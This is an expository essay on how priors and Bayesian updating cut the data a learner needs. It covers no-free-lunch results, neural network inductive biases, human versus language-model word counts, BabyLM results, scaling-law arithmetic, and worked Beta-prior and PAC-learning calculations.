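# How far prior knowledge and Bayesian updating reduce the data a learner needs

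## Priors, evidence and why some learners need so much data

Learning from examples means using cases already seen to predict new ones. A child who has met a few dogs recognizes the next one, and a spam filter trained on thousands of labeled messages sorts new messages. Researchers compare such learners by their *sample efficiency*, which is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the amount of data a learner needs to reach a chosen level of performance. People often learn a new word or a simple game from a few examples, while many machine-learning systems have needed orders of magnitude more.

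One explanation of the difference is that people already know a good deal about words and games, so they need examples only to settle what that knowledge leaves open. Bayesian inference describes mathematically how prior knowledge combines with new data.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example in which the data alone cannot determine the prediction. An unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves and must predict what 0 maps to. About 288 quintillion rules (19^16) fit these observations, and exactly 19^15 of them give each of the 19 possible answers. The natural answer is 0, which assumes that the rule leaves every number unchanged. Another rule takes x to x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x −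 11), wrapping round at 19 as a clock wraps round at 12. It fits the observations because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, but it maps 0 to 9.

A learner that starts by treating all rules as equally likely will therefore never generalize. Each observation eliminates the rules that contradict it and leaves the rest equally likely. Even after the learner has seen eighteen of the nineteen numbers, its guess at the last one has only a 1-in-19 chance of being right.

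Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner scores exactly 50% on unseen cases with yes/no labels, averaged over all possible ways of labeling them, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) recounts. In most of those labelings, the labels follow no pattern. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether real problems are like that, and there is little reason to think they are.

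A learner needs something besides the data to make it prefer one generalization to another. This is called an *inductive bias*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts that every purely data-driven procedure must have one, but rejects the sceptical conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. Many standard methods take as input a model of the problem, which people choose anew for each application and can have good reasons for choosing.

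Experience with earlier problems can supply the bias, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that using old problems to predict new ones is itself a learning problem, so by the same counting it needs a bias too. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with one fixed number rule. Every day brings a number, and only the creatures whose rule gives the right answer survive. If the first generation holds all rules in equal proportion, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. If simple rules are more common from the start, as the authors think likely in real biology, the survivors do well whenever the right answers follow a simple rule.

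### Bayes' rule and a dark lamp

A Bayesian learner expresses its inductive bias as probabilities. Its *hypothesis space* is the set of explanations or rules it is able to consider. The *prior* is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees the data at hand, the *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true, and the *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. Bayes' rule connects them:

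P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P(E) is the probability of the evidence, summed over all the hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose a lamp won't light, and its owner considers two explanations, a dead bulb and faulty wiring. She gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, because bulbs fail far more often than wiring. She fits a new bulb and the lamp stays dark. The probability of this is 0.05 if the old bulb was at fault, since the new one would also have to be defective, and 1 if the wiring was at fault.

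| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bulb at fault | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.31 |
| Wiring at fault | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.69 |

The two products sum to 0.145, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. After a single failed bulb, the owner's belief in the bulb theory has fallen from 0.9 to 0.31.

*Bayesian updating* means doing this repeatedly, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next observation. A second failed replacement would lower the probability of the bulb theory to about 0.02. Before trying the second replacement, the owner can forecast the result by averaging the predictions of her two hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. The probability that the next bulb will fail too is 0.31 × 0.05 + 0.69 × 1 ≈ 0.71. This averaged forecast is called the *posterior predictive distribution*.

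When a hypothesis rules out the evidence, its likelihood is 0 and the learner discards it. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as zeroing and rescaling. The learner sets the probabilities of the contradicted possibilities to zero and multiplies the others by a common factor, which preserves the ratios among them. The learner with the number rules made no progress because it started with equal probabilities, and no observation could change the ratios among the rules that survived.

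### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which do not work from a written list of hypotheses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these networks as layers of connected processing nodes, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. Each node passes a number to nodes in the next layer, and every connection has an adjustable strength, called its *weight*. At the start, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

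Training changes the network's weights a little at a time. The network receives an example, such as a photograph labeled "cat", and produces an output. A formula measures how far the output is from the correct label. The training algorithm then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would shrink the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. This repeats over a great many examples. Nobody gives the network a description of a cat, but in image networks the first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of these, such as faces. In Bayesian terms, each setting of the weights encodes one hypothesis, and training searches for a setting that fits the examples.

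Botvinick and colleagues give two reasons why learning was so slow in the reward-trained game-playing networks built from about 2013 on. First, each adjustment has to be small, because a large one would overwrite what the network learned earlier, so no single example can change the network as much as the failed bulb changed the lamp owner's beliefs. Second, a generic network has a weak inductive bias, meaning that it can fit a very wide range of patterns, and only data can rule out the wrong ones.

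The number rules show how much more data a flexible learner needs. A learner that considers only straight-line rules, of the form ax + b with wraparound, has 361 candidates, and two observations leave one. A learner that also considers cubic formulas has 130,321. Each observation divides the number of candidates by 19, so after three observations 19 cubics remain, each giving a different answer for 0, and a fourth observation leaves one. A learner that allows every possible rule has to see all nineteen numbers. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) states the general principle that the number of training examples a learner requires grows with the capacity of its hypothesis space, roughly the variety of patterns that the space can fit.

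However, Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of 361 rules, all beginning x³ − 4x², which contains the odd formula that turns 0 into 9. This family is the same size as the straight-line family and fits the three observations equally well. Counting candidates therefore gives a reason to choose a small family, but doesn't help a learner decide which small family to choose.

### Hypothesis space, prior and updating

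Discussions of Bayesian learning often conflate three things that can be right or wrong independently: which hypotheses a learner can consider, how it spreads probability over them, and whether it updates correctly.

Suppose the lamp is dark because the whole street has lost power, but the owner's hypotheses don't include a power cut. After two failed replacements she is 98% sure that her wiring is faulty, and a third will make her surer, even though she updates correctly each time. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes the same failure in models that are too simple for their data. The posterior concentrates on a wrong solution because the model cannot represent the right one. But a well-chosen restriction on the hypotheses is a form of knowledge. *Bayesianism* (Rescorla, 2024) notes that Bayesian models of language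 acquisition typically admit only certain grammars as candidates.

Even with the two original hypotheses, a different prior changes how much data an owner needs. An owner who gives faulty wiring a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1 will still be 98% sure of the bulb theory after one failed replacement. She needs three failures before she favors the wiring, two more than the first owner, although both owners' hypotheses include the true one. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) distinguishes a hypothesis space from a prior in the same way, noting that classical learning theory gives all members of the space equal standing, while a prior ranks them.

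A large hypothesis space does not by itself mean that a learner needs a lot of data, because the ranking of the hypotheses also matters. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that there is no need to restrict the hypothesis space, provided that the learner prefers simpler solutions within it. In his curve-fitting example, a formula with powers of x up to 15 can match almost any small dataset, but on its own it generalizes poorly. Wilson added a penalty that grows with the power, so that the formula uses higher terms only when they are needed to fit the data. Across several problems and dataset sizes, this version did as well as or better than both a simple quadratic and the unpenalized formula. A learner with a large hypothesis space needs a lot of data when it spreads probability too evenly across that space.

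Rescorla gives the standard example of updating incorrectly. A disease affects 2.5% of people, and a test for it errs 5% of the time in either direction. A patient who tests positive may ignore the 2.5% prior and conclude that he is almost certainly ill. Bayes' rule puts the probability at about 33%, because more healthy people than sick people test positive.

Even a learner that updates correctly may not generalize from its data. *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that after seeing a hundred black ravens, whether one should expect the next to be black depends on the prior, since only some perfectly consistent priors lead to that expectation. Updating combines the knowledge in the prior with the information in the data and adds nothing else.

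Ordinary training of a neural network ends with one setting of the weights. A full Bayesian treatment would average the predictions of all settings, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. In the lamp example, using only the more likely theory means predicting with certainty that the next bulb will fail, while averaging gives a 0.71 probability of failure. Wilson and Izmailov argue that averaging matters most for large networks, because many quite different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well.

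### Stated and unstated priors

Neural networks, like Bayesian learners, have priors, in the form of inductive biases. A network with no inductive bias would be unable to generalize, like the learner with 288 quintillion rules, yet networks do generalize. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces their biases to the architecture, the training algorithm and the handling of the data. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, which builds in the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Engineers who add rotated or enlarged copies of their training pictures also supply knowledge, in this case that rotating or enlarging a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows.

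In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured such a bias directly. They took small networks that map seven yes/no inputs to a yes/no output, giving 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. They drew random weights a hundred million times and recorded which function each draw produced. The untrained networks were strongly biased toward simple functions, those with short descriptions. They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

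The team also weakened the preference for simplicity by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, and the networks then made markedly more errors on simple targets. Even the weakened preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. This was not enough to offset the far greater number of complicated functions, since the number of functions doubles with every added bit of description length.

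These measurements are slightly at odds with Botvinick and colleagues' description of generic networks as "extremely low-bias learning systems", but both can be true in the sense that matters for sample efficiency. A general bias toward simple functions lets a network do better than pure guessing, but it contains no information about how people form letters or what usually happens in a game when the player touches a spike. A learner without that specific knowledge has to get it from examples.

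A researcher can read a stated prior and change it before any data arrive. A neural network's prior is unstated, so someone has to run experiments on the network to learn what it is. Mingard and colleagues carried out a full analysis for seven inputs, but they could not do the same for their image-recognition networks, which were too big for them to calculate the likelihoods directly.

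## How large the gap is and how much better training closes

Language is the easiest area in which to compare people with machines, because researchers can estimate how many words each has received. The machines in this comparison are language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text.

### Counting the words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a soft upper limit of about a million words heard per month, or 60 million by age five. Children in places where adults talk little hear closer to 100,000 a month, or 6 million by age five, and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. By age twenty, people have taken in between about 30 million and 400 million words, with keen readers at the top of the range. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026)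 cites about 50 million words by age five, when children already process syntax much like adults.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar estimate in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, roughly three quarters of an English word. At that rate, eighteen years of sixteen-hour days would give about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, but the difference is trivial compared with the figures for machines.

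| Learner | Language input |
|---|---|
| Child of five (Frank) | 6 to 60 million words |
| Adult of twenty (Frank) | 30 to 400 million words |
| Adult (Patel) | about 200 million tokens |
| GPT-3, 2020 (Frank) | 500 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla, 2022 (Frank) | 1 trillion tokens |
| Frontier models, 2026 (Patel) | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |

The last row is an estimate, since many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but it is plausible. DCLM-Pool, the public collection of web text that supplied the training data for *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), holds 240 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times an adult's 200 million, and 200 trillion is a million times the adult's total. In 2023, Frank estimated the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, and training sets have grown since then.

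But these ratios compare learners that have learned different things. A frontier model is trained on text about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no adult has read, so some of the extra text goes toward broader knowledge. A fairer comparison would hold either the data or the task constant.

### Evolution and the senses

People do not start from nothing, and a common reply to these counts is that evolution was our pretraining (the first, large-scale training of a model on general data). Patel answers that the genome is too small for this. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, because each of its three billion letters has four possible values and so needs only two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in total. That is too little to specify the brain's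 roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. In Patel's view, evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, and the learning happens within a lifetime.

This is a good argument against inherited weights, but I don't think it touches an inherited prior, which can be very short.

In the number example, restricting the learner to straight-line rules cut the observations it needed from nineteen to two, and the restriction fits in half a line of text. Evolution may have supplied prior knowledge of this kind. Frank's candidates are an innate "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or constraints in the brain's wiring that make such knowledge emerge quickly. The genome's 750 megabytes could hold a lot of knowledge this compact.

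Patel's other reply is harder to answer. Even if evolution accounts for the trillions of tokens in pretraining, it does not explain why a pretrained model needs so much data for each further skill. He says AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading schemes. A student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's sixteen years of everyday physical experience as training data, Patel finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least three or four orders of magnitude more. His objection applies to learning that changes the model's weights, since pretrained models can also learn some tasks from a few examples in their input.

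Another objection is that the counts leave out what children see, hear and touch. Frank includes this sensory experience among his explanations for the gap, because it ties words to things, whereas a language model has to learn about the world mostly from text. Patel estimates that including it would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but he doubts that it matters much, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

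That evidence shows that no single one of these channels is essential, but not that a learner could do without all of them, since a blind child still hears, handles objects and moves around. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. This is doubtful for those who grow up among signers, because signing is a full language. Even if one accepts the objection entirely, it doesn't close the gap, because a hundred billion tokens is still a hundredth of ten trillion.

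### The same new facts for people and models

Frank also warns that much of the apparent difference may come from unequal tests. Researchers tend to give language models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of support. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, avoided this problem by teaching people and models the same new material.

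The 72 participants learned invented rankings of five famous Americans (Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) by skill at chess. In each of twenty rounds, they judged the same eight statements about neighbors in the ranking as true or false, and found out after each answer whether they were right. The two names in a pair always appeared in the same order. Participants then took a test without feedback that covered every pair of names in both orders. Some questions required reversing a learned fact (if Lincoln is better than Einstein, then Einstein is worse than Lincoln), and others required combining several facts.

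Han and McClelland fine-tuned three open models of 67 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, usually weights) by further training their weights on the same statements. People took ten rounds on average to pass 90% accuracy on the eight statements, and the fine-tuned models took 35. When the researchers instead put the statements and answers in the models' input and left the weights unchanged, the models passed 90% within two rounds.

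The gap between people and models was wider on the test. People averaged 86% to 90%, depending on whether the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most would expect. The fine-tuned models averaged 73% to 79%. They remembered the learned statements perfectly but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. Models given the statements in their input scored between the fine-tuned models and people.

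A factor of 3.5 in learning speed is tiny compared with a factor of 50,000, and it depends on training settings that the researchers chose after only a limited search. The human scores are also somewhat inflated, because the analysis excluded the 18 participants who never reached 80% on the learned statements, while every model reached that threshold. The models' failure to generalize is more informative. Of the 54 remaining participants, 37 said they relied heavily on an explicit ranking during the test, and those with a ranking in mind scored about ten percentage points higher than the others. When one of the models received the ranking as a single line of text, it also answered almost everything correctly.

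A learner that assumes the facts form a single order can answer all forty test questions from the four comparisons between neighbors, because these rule out all but one of the 120 possible orders of five people. A learner that stores eight separate statements learns nothing about the other thirty-two questions.

### A child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from a limited amount of text. Teams may use at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition. Counting repeats, a model may be trained on at most a billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, or about ten passes through the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps this limit for this year's contest. Teams may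 choose their own texts or use the organizers' collection, which mixes speech to and by children with children's books, film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

One of the main tests is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score roughly 90%, and their pooled judgments reach 96%. Bazin and colleagues found the best result with GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries were comparable on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

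On this test, a child-sized amount of text gets a model most of the way. Models do worse on other tests. Bazin and colleagues describe a benchmark of rarer constructions, the ones linguists cite when they argue that children must have innate grammatical knowledge. A small GPT-2 model scored 65% on it after 10 million words, and it hardly beat chance on forming questions with any corpus under 100 million words. BabyLM models also don't reliably learn from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism for this appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times what Patel thinks an adult has taken in. A model may also see each sentence ten times during training, whereas a child hears it once.

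The most successful methods changed the network or what it has to predict. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. Networks that fill in hidden words have generally done better at this scale than those that only predict the next word, such as the plain GPT-2 baseline, which reached 75% on BLiMP with 100 million words. In 2025 the Strict award for language tasks went to a diffusion model, which learns to restore randomly hidden words, and the Strict-Small award went to a model whose training concentrated on the hidden words that were hardest for it to predict. Progress had slowed by 2025. The Strict winner averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 of the organizers' best GPT-BERT baseline, and the Strict-Small winner beat its baseline by one point, 58.3 to 57.3.

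Curriculum learning, which presents easy text before hard text as parents and schools do, was the most popular approach in 2025, but it has mostly disappointed. Bazin and colleagues report no consistent benefit from ordering text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. Using the model's own predictions to choose what it trains on next has worked better, and Bazin and colleagues count both 2025 language-task winners as loose examples of this method.

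Training models on input more like a child's has not helped much either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Choshen and colleagues closed the separate tracks for pictures and for interaction with a teacher model, partly because too few teams entered. No entry with pictures had beaten the baselines, and no interactive entry had beaten the Strict models. This is weak evidence against Frank's suggestions that sensory grounding and social interaction explain children's efficiency, because captioned photographs and a language model that grades stories are poor substitutes for what children see and how they interact with people.

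The 2026 results so far are broadly similar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on May 6 was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. In Strict-Small, the model that led the public leaderboard on September 8 had an overall score of 42.25, an average of nine measures, against 41.80 for the best model from another team (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*). An autonomous AI research system, Qiushi Engine, developed the leading model, partly by adding compact restatements of the training texts and by hiding more of the nearby clues to a missing word. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, below the 81% that GPT-BERT reached in 2024, when teams could repeat the text as often as they liked. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, all ten scored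 between 36 and 41, where guessing gives 37.5.

### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited computing

BabyLM limits repetition, and most of its teams have modest computers. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) removed those limits in *Pre-training under infinite compute* and asked how much a model can learn from a fixed text with unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be Patel's figure for an adult. They measured *loss*, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that comes next.

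Using more computing in the usual ways, by making more passes through the text or training a larger network, soon stopped helping. The models began to overfit, meaning that they memorized the training text and predicted new text less well. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger *weight decay* fixed this. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero throughout training, so a weight stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The best setting for the largest networks was about thirty times the usual one. With stronger decay, larger networks again did better than smaller ones.

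The team then trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called *ensembling*. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as data by calculating how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. It would need 2.29 times as much to match strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match strong weight decay combined with ensembles. Both figures are extrapolated to infinitely large networks, and the second also assumes infinitely many networks in the ensemble. For models the team actually trained, the figure was 2.09 times for the best single network and 3.75 times for the best ensemble, which had five networks. The advantage was about the same at every dataset size they tried, up to 1.6 billion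 tokens.

They also report a 17.5-fold data saving in an easier setting, where they trained an already pretrained Llama model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, using 4 billion tokens, beat an ordinary run on 73 billion. Slightly more than half of the improvement over the ordinary 4-billion-token run came from smaller batches and repeated passes, before any ensembling, so the comparison partly reflects the baseline's poor settings.

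Both techniques are somewhat Bayesian. Weight decay acts roughly like a prior that favors small weights, and an ensemble crudely approximates averaging over many settings of the weights, which Wilson and Izmailov recommend for large networks. But the prior favoring small weights is very general and contains no information about words, grammar or the world.

Later work has added a little more. Xu and colleagues trained networks on both normal text and copies with randomly hidden words, and estimate that this is worth another 1.3 times the data. They measured the gain against single networks with strong weight decay, so it may not multiply the gain from ensembles. Their experiments also suggest that diffusion models had looked so efficient because the next-word models they were compared with had too little weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model had a lower loss than a next-word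 model (3.60 against 3.88), but with strong weight decay the next-word model did slightly better (3.42 against 3.48). Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, ran the same layer of a network many times over, which adds computation but no parameters. At 10 million words, this raised the average score on three tests to 46.2, from 45.1 for the best standard network.

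Repeating or rewording the text also has limits. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) measured how much fresh text repeated or reworded text can replace, and found that the benefit levels off, sooner for larger models. By their fitted formula, if a network has 600 million parameters and twenty tokens of fresh text per parameter, repetition can add the equivalent of at most about four times the original data.

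### What an infinitely large model would save

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps twenty times as many connections as a frontier model has parameters, by Patel's rough figures. So perhaps machines only need to grow. The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to their training runs in 2022, gives a way to check:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

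L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B are constants.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given budget, the best split is the one where a small percentage shift from parameters to data, or the reverse, no longer lowers the loss. This happens when

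0.34 × A/N^0.34 = 0.28 × B/D^0.28

At that point the network term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term, and the two together equal 1.82 data terms. Now let N grow without limit. The network term vanishes, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss is back where it started. Because the data term shrinks only as D^0.28, this allows D to fall by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

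An infinitely large network would therefore need about an eighth of the data. Patel makes the same argument, rounds the reduction to a factor of ten, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The calculation assumes that a curve fitted to finite networks still holds for infinitely large ones. It also assumes that the network sees each token once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, and Kim and colleagues showed that large networks overfit repeated text unless the training changes. The saving depends on the starting point too. Companies often train small networks on far more text than the best split would give them, because small networks are cheaper to run. For a network trained on a hundred times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the same formula gives a saving of about 200 times, mostly because such a network was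 using data inefficiently to begin with.

Newer scaling laws give savings of the same order of magnitude. Qin and colleagues' exponents for a single pass, 0.283 and 0.435, differ considerably from Chinchilla's but also give a saving of 8.5 times. The ends of their confidence intervals give a range of about 6 to 13 times. Xu and colleagues object to adding separate terms for network size and data, because this implies that extra data helps small and large networks equally. In their experiments, it helped large ones more. A law in which the two interact fitted their results much better. At twenty tokens per parameter, it implies a saving of about 8.5 times for a network with a billion parameters and about 5 times for one with a hundred billion. These are long extrapolations, since they fitted the law to at most 400 million tokens.

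Multiplying the 8.5 by Kim and colleagues' 5.17 gives about 44, although this counts part of the benefit of large networks twice. If the gap is 50,000, the low end of Patel's range, a factor of more than 1,000 remains. The comparison is still loose, because the formula describes the data needed to match a model's loss on web text, and no adult could predict the next token across all the languages and subjects on the web.

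Within the Chinchilla formula, any larger saving has to come from B or the exponent on D, which describe how much a learner gets out of its data. Halving B would reduce the data needed for the same data term about twelvefold, and dividing it by 25 would reduce the data about 100,000-fold. Adding parameters does not change B, but a better inductive bias could.

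## How a prior takes the place of data

One way to measure prior knowledge is to count the extra examples a learner without it would need to do equally well. Estimating a coin's bias is the simplest case, because a short formula gives that number.

### Estimating the bias of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a learner has to estimate that rate from n tosses. The obvious estimate is the raw frequency, the share of tosses that came up heads. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the possible rates, usually a *Beta distribution*. Two numbers fix its shape: the mean m, which is the learner's initial guess, and the *prior strength* s, which is the number of imaginary tosses to which the prior is equivalent. After k heads in n real tosses, the learner's estimate is

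(k + s × m) / (n + s)

This is the frequency of heads the learner would get by adding s imaginary tosses, a share m of them heads, to the real ones. Statisticians write the prior as Beta(a, b), where a is the number of imaginary heads and b the number of imaginary tails, so the strength is a + b. In medicine, *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) defines this strength as the number of patients whose data would be as informative as the prior.

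The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, over many repetitions of the n tosses. Luck in the tosses contributes one part of it and the error in the initial guess contributes the other:

error = [n × 0.16 + s²(m − 0.8)²] / (n + s)²

The 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, the variance of a single toss. Setting s to zero gives the error of the raw frequency, 0.16/n, which is 0.032 after five tosses. A learner with m = 0.8 and s = 10 has an error of 0.0036 after the same five. The raw frequency reaches that error after 45 tosses, so the prior replaces 40 tosses.

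Forty is four times the prior's strength because the guess happened to be exactly right. The ten imaginary tosses contain exactly eight heads, whereas ten real tosses usually give some other number. A fairer test averages over many coins whose true rates follow the prior distribution. The average error is then c/(n + s) for the Bayesian estimate and c/n for the raw frequency, with the same constant c, so a prior of strength 10 is worth exactly ten tosses. Priors matter most when data are scarce, because ten tosses are a large addition to five but a negligible one to ten thousand.

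The worth of a prior also depends on what the learner wants to know. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) measures it by the effect on a decision about which of two treatments is better. If both treatments help 40% of patients, using the prior Beta(4, 6) for both is worth 10 patients, Beta(1, 9) is worth 7, and Beta(9, 1) is worth 12, even though its mean is 90%. All three priors have a nominal strength of 10. An error common to both guesses largely cancels when the treatments are compared.

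### How wrong a useful guess can be

An imperfect prior still helps if its error is lower than that of the raw frequency. Write θ for the true rate and v for θ(1 − θ). The condition is

[n × v + s²(m − θ)²] / (n + s)² < v/n

Multiplying out and cancelling the n²v that appears on both sides leaves n × s²(m − θ)² < v(2ns + s²). Dividing by ns² gives

(m − θ)² < θ(1 − θ)(2/s + 1/n)

With a strength of 10 and five tosses, the guess can be off by 0.25 and still improve the estimate, so any guess above about 0.55 helps with this coin. This margin shrinks with more tosses but never falls below 0.18, so a guess of 0.65 helps at every sample size. A guess of 0.5 with the same strength makes the estimate worse from the third toss on.

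*A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches* (Neath and Langenfeld, 2012) reviews a more general form of this condition, which Samaniego and Reneau proved in 1994. This general form applies to any estimate that is a weighted average of the data and a guess. Even a guess three standard errors from the truth improves the estimate if the data get more than 80% of the weight. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that the Bayesian estimate is more accurate unless the statistician is both "misguided" (has a poor guess) and "stubborn" (gives it too much weight).

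This is encouraging for anyone with a rough guess at the answer, but they still can't determine how much weight to give the guess, because that depends on its unknown distance from the truth.

### Choosing among rules

A spam filter or an image classifier has to choose a whole rule rather than estimate one number. Suppose the hypothesis space H contains |H| rules, one of which is always right, and the learner picks any rule that fits all its examples. Suppose also that the examples come independently from the same source as future cases.

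Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits n examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules. The probability that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εn). To keep this below some small δ, the learner needs

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

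where ln is the natural logarithm. Theorists call this *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning: δ sets how probable success must be, and ε how approximate the rule may be.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner choosing among 2^20 rules, about a million, needs 169 examples to have a 95% chance of finding a rule with at most 10% error. With 2^1000 rules, a 302-digit number, it needs 6,962. The number of examples grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of rules, so each halving of the hypothesis space saves (ln 2)/ε examples. One bit of knowledge, the answer to a yes/no question that eliminates half the rules, therefore saves about seven examples at 10% error and about seventy at 1%.

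The guarantee covers the worst case, so it often requires far more data than a learner needs. For the 361 straight-line rules on the numbers 0 to 18, it requires 89 examples, though two different observations are enough to find the rule. The formula allows for bad rules that are right almost 90% of the time, but two different straight-line rules agree on at most one of the nineteen numbers.

Kun (2014), in *occams razor and pac learning*, explains that people call this result the Occam's razor theorem because, if a learner can find a fitting rule in either of two hypothesis spaces, the smaller space gives the stronger guarantee. The connection goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), which proved that a fast method for finding nearly the shortest rule consistent with the observations is enough for learning. A textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*, adds that a rule loses predictive power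 as its length approaches that of the data, since a rule that long could simply be a copy of the examples.

### Paying by the rule

The count |H| treats all rules alike. A prior P(h) can favor some of them, and the same proof still works if each rule gets its own share δ × P(h) of the permitted failure probability. A bad rule h fits n examples with a probability below its share once

n ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

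Since the prior probabilities add up to 1, the total risk of failure is still at most δ. With the same ε and δ as before, a learner that ends up with a rule of prior probability 2^−10 needs 100 examples, even if the hypothesis space is infinite. If 2^20 rules are equally probable, the learner needs 169 examples, as before. But at most 1,024 rules can have a probability of 2^−10, so reducing the number of examples needed for some rules increases it for others. A rule with a prior probability of 2^−100 needs 724 examples.

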